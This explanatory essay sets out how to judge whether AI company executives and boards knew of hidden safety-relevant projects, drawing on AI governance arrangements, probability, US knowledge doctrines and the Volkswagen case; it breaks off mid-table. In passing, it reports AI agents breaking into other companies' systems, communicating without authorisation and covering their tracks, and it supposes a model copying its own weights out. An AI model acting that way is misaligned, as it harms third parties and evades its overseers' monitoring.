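# Judging whether an AI organisation's leaders knew of hidden safety-relevant projects

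## Leaders, hidden projects and four ways a project can be hidden

Companies that develop advanced AI do much of their work in secret, and most of their staff see only their own part of it. Some of this work is safety-relevant, meaning that it bears on whether an AI system could cause serious harm or whether the company keeps its safety commitments. When such work comes to light late, someone such as a regulator, journalist, director or employee has to judge whether the company's leaders knew of it. "Leaders" here means the chief executive, the other top executives and the board of directors. They often know different things, so a finding about one of them may not show much about what the others knew.

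Whether leaders knew of a hidden project affects what should happen next. If a research team trained a dangerous model and told nobody above it, the leaders need better information and the team has to answer for the concealment. If the chief executive approved the project and asked staff to leave it out of the board's papers, better reports to the chief executive would change nothing, and the board would have to restrict or replace that person. If the board had agreed too, only somebody outside the company could act. An employee who warns an executive may end the project if the executive was deceived, but may only reveal who objects if the executive approved it.

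Whether leaders knew of a hidden project matters when something has gone wrong and a board has to choose between disciplining a team and removing a chief executive, even though the harm is the same either way. It matters less when deciding how far to trust a company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a good rule for deciding how far to trust a company, and applying it doesn't require knowing what an executive knew, but it helps less with the board's choice.

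### Who runs an AI company, and what each of them sees

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects those recommendations and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. A chief executive making that decision normally sees a recommendation with a summary of the tests, and probably not the test records.

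The head of research usually divides staff and compute (the company's computing capacity, mainly specialised chips) among projects, so a large training run is hard to start without the research office noticing. The head of security sees who opened which files, which machines contacted the internet and whether anything leaked. The chief executive learns what either of them knows only if someone reports it.

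Safety researchers may learn of a danger before any executive does. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they "see risks before anyone else" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI had fired the three the week before, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. They had an interest in stressing the value of their work, but the claim is plausible because the people who run the tests read the results first.

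Boards meet periodically and work largely from papers that management prepares. Directors can ask for more, but only if they know there is something to ask about. Many boards give safety to a small committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the safety and risk committee at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Not every board decides on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements to defer release decisions to the board. An Anthropic director who never heard of a risky model might therefore struggle to show that anyone broke a rule by not mentioning it.

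Some companies have another body above the board. At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, places the Safety and Security Committee inside the non-profit and confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives everything it regularly gets, plus any additional safety information it is given.

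These are strong rights, but they depend on what the company's board receives. If management leaves a project out of the board's papers, Kolter's copy will lack it too. The agreement also requires the company to give the non-profit reasonable access to staff and advanced research, and the non-profit's board makes the final decision in any dispute over how much. That access could reveal a project missing from the papers, but somebody has to suspect something before using it.

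The two OpenAI boards also share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, counts eleven Foundation directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. The critics object to conflicts of interest, but the overlap also matters to an investigator because a fact that reached the full company board reached nine of the Foundation's eleven directors at the same time. It may have reached the other two as well, since Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board and Kolter may attend its meetings.

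Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is further removed from daily work. Anthropic describes its trustees as having no financial stake in the company. They choose four of the seven directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust's powers rest on a special class of shares, and the trustees receive advance notice of certain key company actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside counsel. For most other information, they presumably depend on what the company or its directors choose to tell them.

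### What can count as a hidden project

A hidden project is internal work whose existence, purpose or results somebody kept from people whose role entitled them to know. Ordinary secrecy does not qualify. OpenAI treats the internal designs of its models as one of its most closely guarded secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic gives staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, "employee-like access", but excludes model designs from what its own staff should share with them. Neither practice hides anything from the executives and directors responsible for the work.

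An investigator has to establish who was entitled to the information at the time, which can be hard. For example, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board only in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), so nobody can have bypassed that independent committee in 2022.

The simplest example is an undisclosed training run. A team trains a new model on spare compute, records the work as maintenance, and never tells the group that should have tested the model.

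Internal use of an unreleased model is less clear-cut, because such use is normal. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), AI companies already use models internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong commercial reasons never to release their best future models. The use becomes a hidden project when, for example, engineers let a model write code for the company's own systems and conceal that it never passed a safety review. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs such a review before it moves from research into internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and an investigator can ask for that document. The 2026 post also states that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.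 Under that wording, a model could perhaps enter internal use without the committee hearing of it, and it would then be difficult to accuse anyone of hiding it.

When a test result goes unreported, everyone may know about the project itself. For example, a tester finds that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and a manager leaves that test out of the report, calling it a configuration error.

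A secret investigation is the hardest case to judge, because there are honest reasons for secrecy. If security staff suspect that an employee copied a model, telling the whole company would warn the suspect. The investigation becomes a hidden project only when it is also kept from someone like the chair of the safety committee. Leaders can also be left uninformed by mistake. OpenAI's framework lists the ways an incident may be noticed, including automated monitoring, reports from staff or users, and calls from regulators or the press. Its procedures then determine the incident's severity and which internal teams to notify. If an analyst marks a serious incident as minor, the executives may never hear of it, even though nobody meant to conceal anything.

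### The four cases

Hidden projects differ most usefully by who did the hiding and from whom.

| Case | Who knows | Who does not | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hide work from leaders | A team or department | The chief executive, other executives and the board | Audits, reporting channels, consequences for those who concealed the work |
| One leader hides it from another | Often the chief executive | Often the board or its safety committee | The board's own access to information; action against the leader who withheld it |
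| Leaders together hide it from outsiders | Executives and directors | Regulators, customers, the public | Regulators, courts, or whoever can replace the board |
| Nobody hides it, because no human has noticed what AI agents are doing | No one | Everyone | Monitoring of the agents; responsibility for running them without it |

In the first case the motive may be mundane, such as avoiding a review that would delay the team by a month. The second case requires only one person who controls what the others read. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter, though Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection of events. Withholding something from the directors of a controlling non-profit also falls under the second case, since they too are leaders. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so if executives and directors jointly kept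 something from them, that would fall under the third case.

The word "hidden" fits the fourth case less well, because no person conceals the work. The work is done by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods. Over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and OpenAI has since been reviewing their activity and notifying the organisations affected. These events don't establish how much people at OpenAI noticed at the time. The case belongs with the others because the work ran on the company's machines and its leaders were entitled to know of it. Here an investigator asks what monitoring was running and who read the alerts. If an employee read an alert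 and deliberately concealed it, the project belongs under the first case instead.

The same project can be hidden in all four ways in turn. Suppose AI agents start copying files in March and nobody sees it. An engineer notices in April but says nothing. The chief executive finds out in May but doesn't tell the board until July, and the board agrees not to tell any regulator. Whether the leaders knew has a different answer in April, June and August, so a useful finding has to say who knew and when.

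What leaders knew is most uncertain in the first, second and fourth cases. In the third they knew by definition, but an outsider cannot tell at first that a project is of this kind. Governments and the public lack basic information about how companies use AI models internally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. A regulator who hears nothing for six months cannot tell whether staff misled the leaders, the leaders agreed to keep quiet, or no person had noticed anything. Once the story breaks, leaders who had agreed to keep quiet have a strong incentive to claim that staff misled them.

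### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Evidence about what a person knew is rarely conclusive, but two ideas from probability help weigh it. The base rate is how often something is true in comparable cases, before considering the evidence in this one. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the leader knew than if they did not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that teams at 100 companies each carried out a large training run without telling the safety group, and that the chief executive knew at 20 of them. The base rate is 20%. At one of these companies, an investigator finds that the chief executive's office received a spreadsheet listing the run by name. Suppose the office received such a spreadsheet at 60% of the companies where the chief executive knew and at 15% of those where the chief executive did not, since offices receive many attachments that nobody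 opens. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4.

| | Chief executive knew | Chief executive did not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office received the spreadsheet | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Office did not receive it | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The spreadsheet turns up at 24 companies, and the chief executive knew at 12 of them, so finding it raises the probability that the chief executive knew from 20% to 50%. Working in odds is quicker. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or even odds. People often hear "four times as probable" and conclude that the chief executive is 80% likely to have known, but that would be right only if the starting odds had been even.

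If the investigator searches properly and finds no such spreadsheet, the probability falls to 8 in 76, about 11%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 changes nothing. A company's public silence comes close to that if it would have stayed silent whether or not its leaders knew. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both given that the leader knew and given that the leader did not. For example, a calendar entry that an assistant copied from the spreadsheet adds almost nothing to it.

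The base rate is the weak point. Inquiries examine only the projects that came to light and miss those that leaders hid well, which would make the observed share of cases in which leaders knew too low. But journalists and prosecutors may pursue a story harder when a chief executive seems to be involved, which would make it too high. It is therefore safer to try a range of base rates. In the example, the same spreadsheet would give a probability of about 31% with a base rate of 10%, and about 73% with a base rate of 40%.

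## What it means for an executive or a board to know

The spreadsheet in the last example raised to 50% the chance that a chief executive knew of a training run, but "knew" could mean several things. She may have read the line about the run. She may have guessed what the spreadsheet contained and not opened it. Or she may never have thought about it, even though reading it was her job. Lawyers have separate names for these cases, and an investigator who keeps them apart avoids many disputes that seem to be about facts but are about the meaning of "knew".

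### Actual knowledge and what falls short of it

A leader has actual knowledge of a fact when she believes it and it is true. Philosophers usually add that she needs good grounds for the belief, which rules out lucky guesses. This condition seldom decides a case, because a leader who heard something from her own staff has good grounds. How sure she has to be matters more, because executives are rarely certain about work they have not seen. If a chief executive is 95% sure that a team skipped its safety review, and it did, then for most purposes she knows it. If she thinks it as likely as not, she only suspects it.

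An investigator who writes that an executive "probably knew" about a project has doubts about what was in her mind. If the investigator writes instead that she "knew it was probable", the doubts about the project were hers, and the investigator may be quite sure she had them, for instance because she wrote about them in an email.

Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text on WIPO's website), a patent case, someone is wilfully blind if they think a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the copy in the United States, without telling him it was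 a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

SEB sued. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when a customer told it of an earlier lawsuit, and SEB had no direct evidence to the contrary. The Court held that the law required knowledge but that wilful blindness would satisfy it, on two conditions:

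1. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that the fact is true.
2. The defendant must do something deliberate to avoid finding out.

The Court found enough evidence of both. Pentalpha's chief executive held US patents himself and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The judges could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". When asked about this at trial, the chief executive replied that patent searches were not easy, which was why he hired attorneys to do them.

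An executive who never suspected anything, however lazy she was, does not meet the requirement of belief, and one who had a suspicion but never got round to asking does not meet the requirement of deliberate action. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" as a form of knowledge, but the Supreme Court rejected this as too loose on both points.

The same opinion distinguishes two lesser states of mind. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, but does not think the wrongdoing highly probable or avoid evidence of it. A negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not. She is usually said to have constructive knowledge, meaning that by a legal or ethical standard she should have known.

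Suppose a team at an AI company trains a model on pathogen data and skips the required safety review. The head of research might be in any of these positions.

| Term | The head of research |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Believes that the team skipped the review |
| Wilful blindness | Thinks it highly probable, and cancels the meeting at which the team would have told her |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial risk that teams are skipping reviews, and lets training go on without a good reason |
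| Constructive knowledge | Suspects nothing, though a competent head of research would have checked |
| Collective knowledge (of the company only) | Suspects nothing; one engineer knows of the model and another knows that nobody reviewed it |

Supreme Court justices have disagreed about how close wilful blindness comes to knowledge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, *Global-Tech* was the first case in which the Court let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning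 that his client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly presents the lie.

Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors cannot see into a defendant's mind and have to infer knowledge from conduct. In his view, avoiding confirmation is itself some evidence that a person already knew. He added that "the law often permits probabilistic judgments to count as knowledge". Investigators outside a courtroom can likewise treat avoidance as evidence without deciding who was right about the law. They can report what the leader suspected and what she did to avoid finding out, and leave a court to decide whether that counts as knowledge.

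### What the leader knew about the project

Asking whether an executive knew about a project combines at least four questions: whether she knew that it existed, what it did, that it was dangerous, and that somebody was hiding it.

A chief executive who approves a budget containing the line "Project Heron, 2,000 chips" knows that Project Heron exists. If she reads the team's plan, she also knows that it trains a model on pathogen data. She may still not know that the model is dangerous, because she hasn't seen the test results or can't interpret them. Even if she knows all of this, she may believe that the safety committee received the same plan, in which case she doesn't know of any concealment.

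A leader may know of a project without knowing that it is being hidden. Investigators can easily miss this when they find a detailed briefing in the chief executive's files. The briefing shows that she knew of the project, but it shows that she knew of the hiding only if it also mentioned who had not been told, or if she would have noticed the committee's silence. A leader may also hear that a team is deleting its meeting notes, and so learn that it is hiding something without knowing what.

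Knowledge of danger is especially hard to judge at AI companies because experts disagree about what is dangerous. Suppose a safety researcher tells an executive that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the executive sincerely thinks the test was faulty. Even if the researcher was right, the executive did not have actual knowledge of the danger, because she didn't believe in it. She wasn't wilfully blind either, unless she thought the warning was probably correct and avoided a second test. But she did know that a researcher had called the model dangerous. One email can establish that, and it is often as much as anybody can prove.

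### Volkswagen and the weekend mail

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why these distinctions matter. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution on a test bench but let it rise on the road. The fraud became public in September 2015, and the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days. Prosecutors have since tried to establish whether he knew, and from when.

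Volkswagen published its own account in March 2016, while defending itself against shareholders who said it should have warned them earlier. It said that a group in engine development, below the management board (the company's top executives), decided to alter the software. They had to meet a US emissions limit about six times stricter than Europe's within the project's budget and schedule. By Volkswagen's account, they changed only a few of roughly 15,000 algorithms, which they could do within the existing budget and without involving their superiors. Four later events concerned Winterkorn directly.

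| Date | What happened, according to Volkswagen | What Winterkorn could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2014 | Staff put a memo in his large weekend mail about a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group | That two Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the test |
| 14 November 2014 | He received a memo on several product defects, which put the cost of the North American diesel issue at about €20 million | That the issue was still open, and looked cheap |
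| 27 July 2015 | Employees discussed the diesel issue beside a regular meeting on product problems, with him present | Uncertain; he asked for further clarification |
| 4 September 2015 | He received a note about what the company had told US regulators the day before | That the software was an illegal "defeat device" |

Volkswagen said that no document shows whether, or how far, Winterkorn took notice of the May 2014 memo. The memo concerned a study that had measured a gap between road and test emissions without finding the software behind it. Even if he read every word, he would have learned from it that a problem existed, but not what caused it or that anyone was concealing it. The company also argued that a gap alone did not suggest a crime, because every carmaker's vehicles pollute more on the road than in the test. This seems fair as a general point, though the reported gap was unusually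 large and the Californian regulator had asked for an explanation.

The meeting of July 2015 is harder to interpret. Volkswagen had not been able to reconstruct the details and said it was unclear whether those present understood that the software broke US rules. Winterkorn's request for clarification counts against wilful blindness, because someone avoiding a fact does not usually ask about it. It also shows that by then he knew there was something to clarify. How soon he expected an answer, and what he did about it, would be better evidence than the request.

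Volkswagen had an interest in this version, since the shareholders' claim depended on when its executives knew. Its lawyers also wrote the statement while investigators were still working through 102 terabytes of data. Yet the statement doesn't entirely favour Winterkorn, since according to it he attended the July meeting and received both memos.

US prosecutors, however, charged Winterkorn in 2018 with conspiring to cover up the cheating, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues VW, Ex-CEO over Diesel Emissions Scandal, Alleging Massive Investor Fraud* (2019). The SEC (2019), the US markets regulator, then charged him and the company with defrauding investors who bought more than $13 billion of bonds and other securities between April 2014 and May 2015. The SEC's complaint alleged that engineers had told Winterkorn and other executives about the concealment devices at a meeting in November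 2007, according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer. Volkswagen called the complaint "legally and factually flawed", and Winterkorn's lawyer declined to comment on it.

If the allegation about 2007 is true, the memo in his weekend mail hardly matters, because it would have told him of a consequence of something he already knew. If the allegation is false, that mail may have been his first chance to learn of any problem. The two sides therefore disagree about what he knew before the memo arrived, not about how to interpret it, and evidence about his reading habits could not settle the case by itself.

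The shareholder case depends on a different kind of knowledge, namely whether Volkswagen's leaders knew how much the scandal might cost. By the company's own account, its top executives knew by early September 2015 that the software was illegal. Its defence was that they did not know this would matter to the share price, because they expected the problem to involve about 500,000 cars and to cost at most a low three-digit number of millions. The highest earlier US fine had been $100 million for 1.1 million vehicles. Volkswagen has since maintained that its management board had no specific reason to expect a cost that it had to disclose until the US environmental regulator published its notice on 18 September. The scandal eventually cost the company more than $20 billion in the United States. The executives could honestly have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but the investors need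 only prove that someone foresaw a cost large enough to require disclosure, not that anyone foresaw $20 billion.

German prosecutors charged Winterkorn with fraud in April 2019. The court separated his case from that of four other former managers because of his health and began trying him later, but an injury interrupted the hearings. Amann (2024), in *Winterkorn-Prozess wird ab Februar fortgesetzt*, reported a plan to start again in February 2025, with 89 hearing dates. That plan failed, and the court has provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial, according to dpa-AFX's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. In the few days of hearings held, Winterkorn denied all criminal responsibility, and the law presumes him innocent.

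The other four managers went through 174 days of hearings with about 150 witnesses. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* describes engineers insisting that they had warned of the consequences, and superiors insisting that nobody had ever raised anything illegal. The defendants blamed one another and, at no risk to themselves, the absent Winterkorn. In May 2025 the court convicted all four of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, but they have appealed and the judgment is not final.

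dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that the last of the large trials has opened against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the device and failing to stop production. The two defence lawyers who made opening statements rejected the charges. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. Prosecutors are also pursuing more than 30 people over allegedly false testimony in the earlier hearings. A separate investors' case over about €4.3 billion also continues, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende*. It is unclear whether any court will ever decide what Winterkorn knew.

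### An unopened email, and "don't tell me"

Suppose an engineer sends a message about an unreviewed model to a dozen people and copies in the chief operating officer, who never opens it. She has no actual knowledge of its contents, although the company's records show that she received it. Whether she has constructive knowledge depends on her job. If the message went to an address she had set up for safety concerns, she should have read it or had someone read it. If it was one of 300 that day and she was copied as a courtesy, it is hard to say that she should have.

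An executive can learn about a project from an email's subject line without opening the message. She learns nothing from "Weekly notes", but "Pathogen model trained without review" gives her most of what matters, so an investigator should ask what her phone displayed as well as whether she opened the email. Suppose instead that the subject is "Following up on what I mentioned", that the engineer who sent it had hinted the day before at a skipped review, and that she thought he was probably right. If she archives the message to avoid reading it, she meets both conditions in *Global-Tech*. If she leaves it unread because she is travelling, that falls short of wilful blindness, because she is not deliberately avoiding the information.

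An executive who read a message about a model in March knew of the model then, but she may have forgotten it by August. If she says in August that she knows of no such model, her statement may be false without being a lie. An investigator needs separate evidence of what she remembered that day.

An executive who says "don't tell me" is deliberately avoiding information, but the words alone don't prove wilful blindness, because they don't show what she believed. Suppose the head of safety says, "I think the biology team has trained something they shouldn't have," and the chief executive answers, "Don't tell me about it until after the funding round." She has heard a specific claim from someone in a position to know, so she probably believed it unless she thought him unreliable. Her mention of the funding round supplies a motive for not hearing more. She may already have actual knowledge, because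 he told her the main point before she stopped him.

Suppose a chief executive tells her staff in January, "Don't bring me problems, bring me solutions," and they then keep quiet about a model trained in June. She is not wilfully blind to the model, because she was avoiding bad news in general and had no belief about this model, though she may have been reckless in making herself so hard to warn. There are also good reasons for not wanting to know. If the security team is investigating a leak that may have come from the chief executive's own office, she should say "don't tell me", and the team should report to the chair of the board instead.

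Deniability is an arrangement that lets a leader say, truthfully or plausibly, that nobody told her, such as an understanding that lawyers will brief her deputy only by phone. It can be hard to show that a leader set up such an arrangement, because it may have grown out of her subordinates' wish to protect her. An investigator should try to establish when the usual reporting route changed, who changed it, and what that person had just learned.

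### "She should have known, therefore she knew"

After a scandal people often argue like this:

1. The chief executive's job included knowing about every large training run.
2. A competent chief executive would have known about this one.
3. Therefore she knew about it.

The conclusion that an executive knew follows only if she did her job competently, which the argument assumes. Failing to read a report is the kind of thing that makes a person negligent. In law, saying that someone should have known normally implies that she did not.

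The argument persists partly because "must have known", a conclusion drawn from evidence about what was in someone's head, sounds like "should have known", a judgement about that person's duties. According to an internal memo in a US banking case of the 1980s, whoever ran one branch "would have to have known" that something odd was happening. That inference may be strong or weak depending on how visible the odd thing was, but it does not establish whether the manager had a duty to notice.

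An executive's duty to know about a project can be evidence that she did know. Suppose that 100 chief executives each receive a weekly list of training runs, and 70 of them read it. If all we know about one of them is that she received the list, there is a 70% chance that she read it. The other 30 should have known what was on the list and didn't. So the duty makes knowledge more probable to the extent that people in her position carry it out. An investigator can find out how reliably she did so by checking which other lists she answered, corrected or quoted in meetings.

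Evidence that a leader ignored her reports for a year strengthens the case that she was negligent and weakens the case that she knew what they said. Evidence that she read everything does the opposite. Critics who use both kinds of evidence because both make her look bad are weakening each accusation with the evidence for the other.

Hindsight makes the error worse because investigators already know which of the forty lines in a report turned out to matter, and they read that line first. A fairer test is to give the whole report to someone who has not heard of the scandal and see whether the line stands out. Courts sometimes infer that executives knew about matters at the heart of the company's business, but that is an inference about fact and needs its own support.

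An executive who did not know about a project can still be responsible. If she failed to read a safety report, she can deserve dismissal for that alone.

### Adding up what employees know

A company can legally know something that none of its executives knew. Courts ordinarily attribute to a company whatever an employee learned in the course of the job, so a single engineer's knowledge may be enough to establish the company's. The collective knowledge doctrine also combines fragments known by separate people.

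The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known decision to allow employees' separate knowledge to be combined and attributed to their company. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England handed one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash sum above that amount. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The appeal court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their work into components and should not escape liability just because no single person saw the whole.

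Dividing knowledge this way is a form of compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information needed for their task. AI companies do this for good security reasons. Suppose that one engineer knows that a training run used 5,000 chips, another knows that the data was about pathogens, and a clerk knows that no review took place. Under the First Circuit's reasoning, the company knows that it trained a pathogen model without a review, even though no individual there knows it, including the chief executive.

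The case supports that conclusion less than people often suppose. The bank also had to have acted "willfully", and the judge did not let the jury establish that by combining what different employees knew. She required either an employee who wilfully failed to report or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. There was also evidence of individual knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer". The jury nonetheless acquitted both head tellers of the individual charges against them, and convicted the bank.

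Later courts have been wary of extending collective knowledge to intent. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) concerned a contractor that advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material while doing related work for companies with a stake in the outcome, although it had promised to disclose such conflicts of interest. The trial judge told the jury to combine all employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information", and the jury found that the company had knowingly made false claims for payment. The appeal court threw out the fraud verdicts because the instruction allowed the jury to find the company liable even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court cited its earlier decision in a case against Air France, where it had refused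 to combine several employees' carelessness into a wrongful corporate intent. It also cited its decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris, which had called the theory of collective intent dubious.

Compartmentalised companies still face legal risk. The anti-fraud statute in the case covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, and Congress wrote it with "ostrich-like" officers in mind, who insulate themselves from what their subordinates do. If the government can show that a company's structure kept it from learning the truth, that may prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. The investigator then has to ask which people designed the structure and why.

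Collective knowledge is a reasonable basis for holding a company to account, but it is not evidence of what its chief executive knew. An accusation such as "OpenAI knew" or "Anthropic knew" should name a person or department before anyone draws conclusions about the leaders.

### When a board knows

A board has no knowledge beyond what its members know, but it meets as a group, and directors can usually act only together. It makes sense to separate what each director knew from what was presented to the board.

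If only one director hears about a hidden project, say over dinner in March, the others have had no chance to act, so it would be misleading to write "the board knew in March" rather than "a director knew in March". By Volkswagen's account, its executives did not all find out at once either. Its product safety committee had been handling the diesel matter for some time before the summer of 2015, when it set up a task force. At the end of August, a member of the management board realised from the engineers' explanations that the software was illegal. The note to Winterkorn followed on 4 September. Volkswagen does not say when its supervisory board, which oversees the management board, found out.

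Telling a committee is more serious than telling one director, because the board created the committee to receive such news. But how far the news spreads depends on the committee. The two directors on Anthropic's safety committee could learn something the other five never hear, and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee but is not a company director, could know something the company's directors do not. An investigator should find out whether the committee reported to the full board, and whether it passed on the finding or only that it had met.

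Minutes are incomplete evidence of what directors heard. An entry such as "The committee received an update on model safety" could describe a warning of disaster or a ten-minute slide presentation. Directors may also know things that nobody minuted, sometimes because someone asked the secretary to stop writing. The papers attached to the minutes are usually more informative. Unlike directors' memories, though, minutes remain with the company when directors leave. If the board learned of a risk in 2024 and every member has since left, the present directors may know nothing of it, even though the company's records show that the board was told.

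The best rule is probably to say that a board knew of a project once enough directors to act on it had heard about it in terms they could understand, and to name those directors. Whether directors met their legal duty to oversee the company is a separate question from what they had learned.

### When a company becomes "aware" under EU rules

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on when the provider learned of it. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report the incident to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have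 the full facts may send an incomplete report first.

For the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

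Under the code, the period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. If a hospital's network fails on Monday and makes the news, and an engineer at an AI company discovers on Thursday that one of the company's agents caused the failure, the period begins on Thursday. Article 73 refers to awareness of the incident itself, but the result is probably much the same, because the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to the harm. Someone who knows only that a hospital's network failed does not yet know of a serious incident.

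Neither text defines "aware" or specifies whose awareness counts. Both address the company, so the chief executive's ignorance is unlikely to delay a deadline. Otherwise, a company could postpone every deadline by not telling her. Counting from when any employee first sees a sign of an incident would be too strict, since an analyst may reasonably take an odd log entry for a fault. The most sensible reading is that the company becomes aware when somebody whose job includes handling incidents or passing them on understands that the company's system was probably involved. A regulator might well choose an earlier moment, so a company that wants to be safe should count from the earlier one.

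"Becomes aware" also seems to describe actual knowledge. If an AI company's agents break into another company's systems and the only trace is in logs that no human has read, the AI company should perhaps have known, but it would be a strain to call it aware. The code deals with undetected incidents separately by asking signatories to consider ways of finding them, such as following press reports and making it easy for users to report problems.

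An investigator can use the date a company reported an incident as evidence of when the company knew, but not of when a particular leader knew. If OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about a breach on a Friday, somebody at OpenAI knew by that Friday, but the chief executive may have heard of it before that person or a week later.

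## Documents, messages and testimony as evidence of knowledge

An investigator who wants to show what a leader knew usually begins with documents and messages the leader wrote, signed or received at the time. These are better evidence than memories, but being sent a message, opening it, understanding it and acting on it are separate steps, and people often mistake proof of one for proof of all.

It helps to look first for evidence that a leader acted on a message. If a chief executive took a team off a project an hour after getting an email about it, she almost certainly opened and understood the email, and the mail server's records aren't needed to prove she received it. Proof of delivery alone leaves open whether she opened the email, understood it or acted on it. Inaction doesn't show ignorance, because a leader may understand a warning and decide to disregard it.

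### Ranking the documents

The table ranks the common kinds of record from strongest to weakest, based on how often each would turn up if the leader had known nothing.

| Record | What it usually shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction about what to leave out | She knew the fact, and knew that somebody would not be told it | She may have had a good reason, or somebody may have used her name |
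| Her written reply on the substance | She opened the message and understood at least part of it | She may have read only the first lines, or an assistant may have written the reply |
| Her signed approval | She accepted responsibility for the decision | She may have signed a batch of papers, or a summary that omitted the danger |
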